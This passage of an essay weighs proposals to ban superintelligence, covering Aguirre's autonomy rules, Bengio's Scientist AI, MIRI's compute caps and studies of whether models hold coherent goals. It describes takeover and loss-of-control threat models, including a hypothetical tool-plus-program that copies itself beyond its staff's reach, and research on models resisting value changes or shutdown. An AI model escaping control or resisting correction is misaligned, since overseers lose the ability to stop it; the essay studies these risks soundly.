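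*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical that everyone would lose power in this way. When people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. AI could manage their investments, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned for themselves. This might leave a small elite with nearly all the power, but its members would have truthful superintelligent advisers and strong reasons to keep their power. The paper concludes that the convincing versions of the story require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

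This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but a weaker one to the claim that most people would, since they would be just as powerless under an elite. It also uses "misalignment" broadly. In one of its scenarios, companies sell AI that flatters and manipulates people into using it more. Such an AI would be misaligned with its users' interests, but it would not need coherent goals of its own.

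The objection assumes the people at the top could coordinate once they saw the danger. In a discussion of the paper, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its co-authors doubted this. If several small states in an arms race all had superintelligent diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement. Or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other, while the less sophisticated ones feared that any complicated deal was a trap. The co-author said the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and was uncertain about the answer.

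Jedlička makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, he says, whereas in history people organise, resist and change course. This seems a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, but he is right that they give it a small role. The campaign to ban superintelligence is an example of the opposition he expects.

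Kulveit and colleagues think incremental improvements in AI could cause gradual disempowerment, so a ban on superintelligence might not prevent it. If a law allowed AI that matched but did not surpass a good professional at every job, companies could still replace nearly everyone. Miotti's draft treaty, which also bans human-level AI, would do more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest narrower measures, such as taxing revenue from AI, requiring people to oversee critical decisions and limiting what AI may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that avoided the limits would grow richer than those that accepted them, so the limits would have to be international. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would have time to understand and respond to a slow problem with AI's help, so there is less reason to act now than with a sudden takeover.

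### Building it without asking

Unlike the other arguments, the argument from consent could apply even if everything went well. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, told Hardin that nobody building these systems has been "asking humanity if this is OK". If a few companies decided to change everyone's life permanently, people who disliked the change could complain that nobody had asked them, even if they ended up richer.

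Aguirre added that his institute had asked people and they found it unacceptable, but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans. A commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's article wondered whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had the public support the statement calls for. Most technologies did spread without a vote. But people could usually wait to see what a new technology did to others before adopting it, and governments could restrict it later, whereas nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence.

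A ban also affects people without their consent. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and someone with an incurable illness might object strongly to a delay. So the argument shows only that companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence, not that nobody may build it. Respondents seemed to agree that companies should not decide alone, since they most often wanted international scientific organisations or national regulators to decide.

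Building superintelligence without public consent may be an irreversible wrong, because a later vote might not be able to undo it. This argument applies much less to ordinary AI products that people can refuse, so it supports treating superintelligence differently. But a rule requiring public approval would satisfy the argument, so it supports only a ban that lasts until the public approves. Superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth, yet no institution can speak for everyone, and it isn't clear whether a majority in one country may accept the risk on behalf of people elsewhere. Evidence that AI had no goals might lead the public to approve, since many of those polled worried about losing control.

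### Could humanity survive these harms?

Scher and colleagues rank these dangers below an AI takeover because humanity could probably survive them. That seems right about most misuse and most wars, but less clearly so about an obedient superintelligence controlled by a few people. Under a permanent tyranny, people would be alive but would have no prospect of ending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly observes that people might remain numerous and prosperous after permanently losing any influence over the future.

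Scher and colleagues count extreme concentrations of power among the survivable harms. That seems to conflict with their reply to the charge that a halt would encourage authoritarianism, where they warn that superintelligence could make authoritarian rule permanent. Perhaps they mean that people could recover from a government that used weaker AI for surveillance but not from one with an obedient superintelligence. If so, they should rank the second danger much closer to takeover. It would still usually be less bad than extinction, since a ruler might be kind and survivors might eventually find a way out.

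Barnett and Scher rate how risky four possible futures would be. Their ratings for loss of control are the ones that depend most on AI having goals, so it is interesting to see what happens without them:

| Future | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Low | High | Mid |

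Bad lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a global dictatorship. A halt does at least as well as every alternative on each of the remaining risks. But these are judgements by two people who already favour a halt, and they don't count the medicines and wealth that a halt would delay. Anyone who mainly fears dictatorship will also find little reason in the table to prefer a halt to light regulation, since a halt does no better on lock-in.

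Scher and colleagues say that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want at least some years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals could accept this and still doubt that the benefits of a halt would outweigh its harms. Barnett and Scher have a more modest proposal for such people, to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, monitoring and institutions that governments would need to stop AI development. They argue that this would also help against terrorism and international instability. Governments could build the off switch without committing to a halt, and use it if any of these dangers turned out to be worse than expected.

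## Whether to ban all superintelligence or only autonomous systems

A government that built the off switch Barnett and Scher recommend would still have to decide which AI systems to stop. The main proposals define superintelligence broadly enough to cover both a machine that only answers scientific questions and one that runs a company by itself. Some researchers think the danger comes mainly from autonomy, the ability to take many actions in the world without a person approving each one. If they are right, governments could ban very capable autonomous systems and allow equally capable tools without that autonomy.

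Banning only autonomous systems should appeal to people who aren't sure whether AI will have its own goals. An autonomous system might do only what someone has told it to do, so officials could ban autonomy without settling that question. If AI does acquire its own goals, they will be much more dangerous in a system that can act on them.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He links the letters in AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, to autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks AI is most dangerous when it has a high degree of all three. Many systems have only one or two. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that task but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. GPT-4 could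 discuss almost anything, but Aguirre did not count it as autonomous or as a match for human experts.

Under his proposal, the developer of a system strong in one of these properties might need a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before releasing it. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of them before training it, and later submit it to independent audits. For a system strong in all three, a government would have to approve the safety plan before training began. The developer would also have to guarantee, among other things, an off switch that nobody could remove.

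Aguirre would also prohibit any model that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or that ran at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the cap. The speed limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. When he wrote, in March 2025, nobody had yet used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model.

These caps would apply to passive systems too. Aguirre thinks people can probably manage AI tools that stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and he wants to keep AI's general capability near the human level. So he would ban all superintelligence, autonomous or not, and use autonomy to decide how strictly to regulate less capable systems.

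He rejects the critics' view that AI wants nothing, and calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense". He says popular chatbots seldom show such goals because developers train them not to. But his rules don't depend on this belief, since auditors wouldn't need to know where a system's goal came from to test whether it can carry out a long task unsupervised.

### Losing control of an obedient system

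In a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who built them. He says that people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence. It would be a faster and better strategist in any struggle over control. Even if it were perfectly aligned, its thinking would be too fast and complicated for people to supervise. And competition would push companies to hand over decisions and neglect safeguards.

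Aguirre illustrates the speed problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate, so that a year of business takes up about a week of the executive's life. The staff could sincerely want to carry out the executive's wishes, but most of their decisions would be out of date before the executive heard of them. In earlier work, Aguirre compared a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 435* that people might survive and still unintentionally give away their power.

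The argument about a struggle depends on the AI having goals that conflict with ours. The argument about speed doesn't, but it also establishes less. If the slow executive's staff wanted only to follow instructions, they would still stop when the executive told them to. A superintelligence without goals of its own would likewise accept a new task or a shutdown. But people would struggle to understand it, and they could not override a decision once its effects had spread, as the agriculture ministry found with its locust fungus. Being able to stop a system they can't supervise gives people only weak control, though that is far better than none.

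Aguirre recommends no policy in *Control Inversion*. He allows that engineers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by proving mathematically that it has certain properties, such as always obeying an off switch. In *Keep the Future Human*, he says engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for longer ones.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

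Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues offer more support for allowing very capable tools. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and make predictions but not act.

Their design has two main parts. One produces theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities when the answer is uncertain. A chatbot learns partly by imitating what people write, which could give it human ambitions, and partly by earning their approval, which could teach it to flatter. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it observes. If it read a post praising a quack cure, for example, it should try to work out why someone wrote it, without learning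 to write similar posts.

Training a system to predict accurately is supposed to prevent goals because it leaves the system little room to steer events by choosing what to say for its effect, as an agent would. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of drought, a system that says 50% to get a dam built has made a worse prediction, and the training will correct it.

The method could fail where a prediction changes what it predicts. A trusted system's forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could start the run that makes it fail. If developers score a system on whether its published predictions come true, it could learn to steer events by making predictions that make themselves come true. Developers could avoid this by scoring it only on past events, or by asking it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. But they would have to do so consistently, and a company that wanted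 a more persuasive product might not.

Bengio and his colleagues hope scientists will use the system to speed up research, including research on AI safety. They also want it to act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI could estimate how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and block it if the risk is too high. Such a guardrail might have stopped the ministry's system from releasing the fungus.

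In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The paper is a design and a research plan, so its argument that a predictor would stay free of goals at superhuman levels is theoretical. The argument is a good reason to fund the research, but a weak reason to exempt passive superintelligence from a ban before anyone has tested such a system.

### How a tool becomes an agent

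A short program may be enough to turn a good enough tool into an agent. Suppose a company has a predictor that only answers questions. An engineer writes a program that stores a goal, such as winning a contract, and lists twenty possible next actions. The program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the contract, takes the most promising one, and repeats the process in light of the result. Together they could pursue the contract for months, even though the predictor has no goals and the program has almost no intelligence.

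The combination of predictor and program might even escape its owners' control. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of winning the contract but lets the staff stop the program halfway through. Another has a 97% chance because it begins by copying the program and the predictor to computers the staff can't reach. If the predictor reports these chances accurately and the program always chooses the plan with the highest chance, it will choose the second. This is instrumental convergence, although neither part has any drive to survive. The staff can read the program's goal, which no one can do with a goal hidden in a model's weights, but reading it won't help them once the copy is out of reach.

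Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers some of these cases because it includes any system that someone could easily turn into an agent. The predictor would lose its exemption as soon as auditors found that a short program could turn it into one. But he admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, his definition would permit few powerful tools. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the tools less useful. For example, a doctor who asks an oracle about a disease usually wants to know how to treat it.

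Another answer is to use the predictor as its own guardrail. Before each step, the program would also use the predictor to check whether the step might cause serious harm or put the system beyond its owners' control. The plan to make a copy would fail this check. But whoever writes the program could leave the check out, so a law that relied on guardrails would have to bind everyone who builds software around a predictor, and there are far more of them than companies that can train one. The law would be easier to enforce if the predictor ran only on its developer's computers and the developer checked every request.

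Splitting an agent into several smaller models would not get around Aguirre's compute caps, because he would count all the computation that contributed to an answer, including the training of any other AI systems whose output went into it. The count would stop only where a person had made a significant change.

### The price of leaving autonomy out

Even if developers learned to make tools that didn't become agents, many would prefer to sell agents. Aguirre says that companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing workers, and that software that only helps workers can't earn as much. If Soares is right that persistence helps with long tasks, agents will also do some work that tools can't.

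Aguirre replies that society would lose less than the companies would. He cites economic models by Anton Korinek and others in which wages and productivity both rise while AI takes over parts of a job. Once AI replaces the whole worker in these models, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse. He hopes that tools would bring most of the gains without replacing whole workers. Drexler's organisation of limited systems, with people choosing between plans, has a similar purpose. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to find, and calls this "a real cost".

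He would discourage companies from building agents by making the companies strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties. They would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would still apply to passive systems, so a victim would usually have to show that someone was at fault.

Some invented numbers show how this would work and where it would fail. Suppose that making a product autonomous earns a company an extra $3 billion a year but carries a 1% annual chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, so it would leave autonomy out. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $2 billion a year and it would still profit from autonomy. Aguirre agrees that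 liability is the wrong way to prevent disasters on this scale. He wants it mainly because courts could apply it before governments finish writing proper regulations.

Leaving autonomy out of AI systems would also do little to prevent misuse. Aguirre points out that a rich person with terrible intentions could already try to hire chemists to design a new weapon, but would have trouble finding willing ones. A capable and loyal AI tool would remove that difficulty. He would therefore restrict the release of powerful models, since users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download. He also suggests putting an expert virology system in a stricter category even if it is narrow and passive. This seems sensible, but it means autonomy can't be the only test.

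### What MIRI's draft prohibits

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It makes no general exception for tools. An obedient machine that would do this only on someone's orders meets the definition because it has the ability. A machine that only answers questions might also meet it, if giving people a workable plan counts as executing it.

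Inspectors can't apply this definition directly, because only a catastrophe would show conclusively that a system met it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

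Under the draft, anyone who broke these limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, so the only aim that matters here is the developer's.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore train small models at home, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

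Better algorithms would gradually make both limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and someone could train it in a week on an unmonitored cluster. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. It permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if that research does not advance AI's general abilities.

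The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a stricter version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It restricts all research on methods that would make leading models more capable or efficient, and all research on AI other than machine learning. It has no general exemption for research on particular applications.

An inspector could apply all these limits without knowing whether a system had goals. The rule most closely related to goals lets officials pause a training run if they see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". An escape attempt would presumably count, but officials could respond to it without deciding whether the model had a goal.

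### A science model under each rule

Imagine that a laboratory uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on scientific papers and experimental data. The model answers questions in every science better than most experts, but it can't send an email, operate equipment or start a task unprompted.

A ban on autonomous systems alone would not affect a model that is general and intelligent but passive. Aguirre would allow such a model too, after registration, audits and a safety case. But suppose an engineer then spends an afternoon writing a program that lets it run a robotic laboratory for a month. The model would turn out to have belonged in the strictest category, and the developer should have obtained government approval before training it. This is a serious weakness in any rule based on autonomy, because people may not discover how easily a model can become an agent until after it has been built.

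Even though the model only answers questions, Aguirre would also prohibit it if much of its training data came from another AI system that had taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He would add that figure to the model's own training compute, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would exceed his cap.

Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the model would be 300 times over the limit. The coalition's technical body could make an exception, perhaps by classing the model as medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto it. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, an exception would need approval from two-thirds of a fifteen-country council.

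| System | Ban on capable autonomous AI only | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed without permission |
| New passive science model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed after audits and a safety case | Prohibited without an exception |
| The same model running a laboratory | Prohibited | Needs government approval and safety guarantees | Prohibited without an exception |
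| New passive science model, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception |
| Agent from before the agreement, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited | Needs government approval and safety guarantees | Allowed, with limits on further training |

The last row is surprising because Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, so their agreement could prohibit a new tool while leaving an older agent in use. They chose this partly because inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model much more easily than what an existing one is doing. They also judged in 2025 that existing models could do little to help create superintelligence. AI has become much better at research since then, and they acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

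### Whether the claim about goals is only hidden

Drink-driving laws are a useful comparison. In many countries the police only have to show that a driver was over the blood alcohol limit, not that the driver was impaired. But the limit makes sense only because alcohol impairs driving.

MIRI's draft depends on the claim about goals in a similar way. Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The claim about goals doesn't affect whether more computation produces more capable AI, but it greatly affects how dangerous capable AI is. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current algorithms, and they worry most about a takeover. If superintelligence could not have goals of its own, people could still misuse it or build agents around it, but governments might reasonably choose a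 higher limit and concentrate on who could use the strongest systems.

The disagreement would matter for the science model. An official who fears a takeover has to consider that training might have given the model hidden goals, and will probably refuse an exception for a model that large. An official who fears only misuse might let a dozen supervised laboratories have it. Both could sign the agreement, because its preamble warns that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death but doesn't explain how.

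This should make an agreement easier to reach but might make it harder to maintain. As algorithms improved, officials would have to keep lowering the limit on training for it to have the same effect. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either government believed that AI had no goals, it might see no need for the lower limit and let the change lapse.

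## Whether more capable AI systems have more coherent goals

Before letting a lower limit lapse, officials would want to know whether AI systems acquire goals of their own as they become more capable. Some theorists think sufficiently capable systems must acquire them, because anyone could exploit an agent whose preferences contradict each other. Other researchers who tested real models found consistent preferences more easily in the models' answers to questionnaires than in their behaviour.

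### What inconsistent preferences cost

Suppose an AI system that books holidays prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Athens, and Athens to Lisbon. It will pay €1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Athens, and a trader offers it Rome, then Lisbon, then Athens again. The system accepts each time and ends up with the ticket it started with, €3 poorer. It would lose another €3 each time the trader repeated the offers.

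Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses a stricter version, in which the agent knows what choices it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

Many writers on AI safety argue from such cases that very capable AI won't let people exploit it, so its preferences will be consistent and it will act as though it maximises expected utility. That means giving every outcome a score, weighting the scores by probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. They expect an agent like this to want resources and to resist changes to its goals. They often add that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act this way to avoid exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists.

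The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four axioms. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circles like the one above. Another, completeness, requires the agent to either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. But the theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that lose something for no gain, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain its preferences.

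Thornley focuses on completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and might still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. An agent with preferential gaps cannot be represented as maximising a single utility function.

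Thornley argues that a system with this gap in its preferences can avoid being exploited by a trader. Suppose the holiday system has no preference between Lisbon and Athens, and adding a free breakfast to Lisbon wouldn't make it prefer Lisbon. If it swapped Lisbon with breakfast for Athens, then Athens for Lisbon without breakfast, it would lose the breakfast and gain nothing. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It could then accept Athens but would refuse Lisbon without breakfast. He proves that this policy protects the system from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee both the trades and its own later choices. Gustafsson's arguments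 for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail too if completeness does.

This is a good reason to stop claiming that mathematics guarantees utility-maximising AI. It doesn't show that training will produce agents with many gaps in their preferences, or that those gaps would be reassuring. An AI could have no preference between Lisbon and Athens and still firmly prefer to keep running. Perfect consistency wouldn't be alarming in itself either, since a system that always preferred to follow people's most recent instructions would be perfectly consistent.

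### Whether arbitrary goals favour power

If a system did have consistent goals that nobody had chosen, whether it would seek power would depend on the thesis of instrumental convergence. Several philosophers have recently examined this thesis more carefully than its early supporters did. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its existing desires.

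A hypothetical example shows how the first bias can arise. An agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. If every outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, each certain outcome is the best choice about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 29%. The coin toss is best less often because its value is the average of two scores, which is less likely to be very high than a single score. This bias is real but slight, and it falls far short of giving the agent a reason to overthrow anyone.

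The bias towards preserving desires matters more, because it suggests that an agent would tend to resist retraining. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims could be true, since an agent may tend to preserve its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth, but may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A shipping fleet is more useful than a television network to an agent that wants to move iron ore, but less useful to one that wants to change people's minds. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with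 a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything would have both the fleet and the network. This exception makes his general result less reassuring, because a superintelligence is the system most likely to have such a chance.

Even if power would help with nearly every goal, agents won't necessarily pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that Gallow treats these as separate claims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money is useful for almost anything, but most parents who could earn far more by moving abroad alone stay with their families. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that the AI would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

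Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI that didn't care about people at all would give nothing up. If so, the disagreement is about what the AI's other goals are and whether any of them involve people, which theory can't settle.

### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the first large attempt to measure whether AI has consistent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They also swapped the order of each pair, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a score to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each score as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* is

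Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* scores one point higher on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random between pairs of outcomes, its preferences would be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Larger models' choices also fitted the scores better. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

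Some of the preferences are relevant to a ban. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give AI coercive power over people.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in the same eleven countries. It favoured some countries over others when a four-point scale forced it to lean one way, but when a five-point scale offered a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

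They also put survey questions to five leading models and changed only the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the populations of two countries.

People forced to choose may also reveal a slight leaning they would otherwise keep to themselves, so the neutral answers don't prove that the forced ones were meaningless. But a leaning that disappears when the model is allowed not to choose is unlikely to shape much of its behaviour. Khan and colleagues re-examined only the comparison of countries, and their results don't explain why larger models gave more consistent answers across all 500 outcomes.

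Whether a model cares about its own fate seems relevant to takeover. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with a game in which models scored one, two or three points by choosing that number. The researchers told the models to get as many points as they could, but attached a penalty to choosing three, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing two earned the model free time. A model that cared about these things should have given up the extra point once the stakes were high enough. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a coherent pattern of this kind, and 26 showed no trade-off.

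Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current AI lacks unified preferences. But a model that always took three points, whatever the threat, would presumably count as making no trade-off, even though it was just following the researchers' instructions. Some of the apparent incoherence may therefore be obedience, which would be more reassuring.

Mazeika and colleagues had assumed that a model has one true ranking and that random noise affects its choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) examined these circular preferences more closely in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items, including people whom a runaway car might kill. The model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the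 old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found too many circular preferences for any single ranking with independent noise to explain, even after they controlled for wording and the order of the options.

The study suggests that a model is more like a parliament. It has learned from millions of authors with incompatible values, and a group's votes can be circular even when every member's preferences are consistent. On the runaway-car dilemmas, a single ranking could explain the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required nearly five and human raters' choices required between two and three. However, one model's answers about which American cities have more people also required nearly five rankings. City populations are facts, so the extra rankings there probably reflect shaky knowledge, and some of the extra rankings on the moral dilemmas may too. All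 seven models were small, so the study doesn't show whether models' preferences become more consistent as the models improve.

### Whether preferences guide behaviour

A system can rank outcomes without having the goal of bringing any of them about. Most people would rather their city's football team won than lost, but few do anything to help it win. Several recent studies have therefore tested whether models act on the preferences they report.

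Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked options consistently. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the others. They then had each model compete at writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and told it that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for either something it had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other models judged pairs of these texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised for each.

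The work the models did for outcomes they preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. It should have been better if the models had cared about the prizes. They were able to do better work, because when the researchers urged them to try hard, their texts won 77% of the time. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, winning only about 40% of comparisons with texts written for no cause. So what a prize meant could affect their work, but their own rankings of lives and policies didn't. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can give consistent answers without having goals behind them, although people don't always do better work for sponsors they like either.

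Other researchers have studied models' real choices and found more. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise *Alignment Revisited* (2025) for comparing what models said about moral principles with what they would do in imaginary scenarios, such as controlling a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues had 20 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose.

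The models avoided tedious work such as sorting words into alphabetical order, and more capable ones avoided it more. They also preferred abstract reflection to practical questions, and avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. Nobody seems to have trained these preferences on purpose, and an aversion to tedium is commercially unhelpful. This supports one step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that training can instil drives its designers didn't intend. But the models did the work they had chosen, and the experiment didn't test whether they would resist doing something else.

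Wang and colleagues also found that circular preferences became rarer as capability rose. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation was −0.67. Some weak models habitually chose by position, either the first option or the second, which creates circular preferences. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60. When models chose between workplace tasks, excluding the models with this habit left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a model can stop choosing by position without gaining goals.

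The researchers also ran sessions in which the models had no assigned task but could search the web and run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Neither activity is obviously a first step towards a takeover, although each session lasted no more than ten turns.

Models' choices generally seem to be better evidence of their preferences than their answers to questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from risky choices described models' later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. Wang and colleagues add that the same study found only moderate coherence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how they would play simple games.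 The clearest mismatch was in how much money the models took for themselves. Questionnaires may therefore be least reliable about self-interest, which people worried about takeover most want to know about.

Models' attitudes to risk look steadier. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to a survey about risk with their responses to dilemmas. The two were related under all three wordings, and more strongly when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that more reasoning might make preferences more coherent.

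### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning by studying mistakes instead of preferences. If an AI pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way every time. If it is merely confused, its mistakes should vary. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

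error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The incoherence score is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose answers vary but average out to the right one scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't just due to hard questions taking longer.

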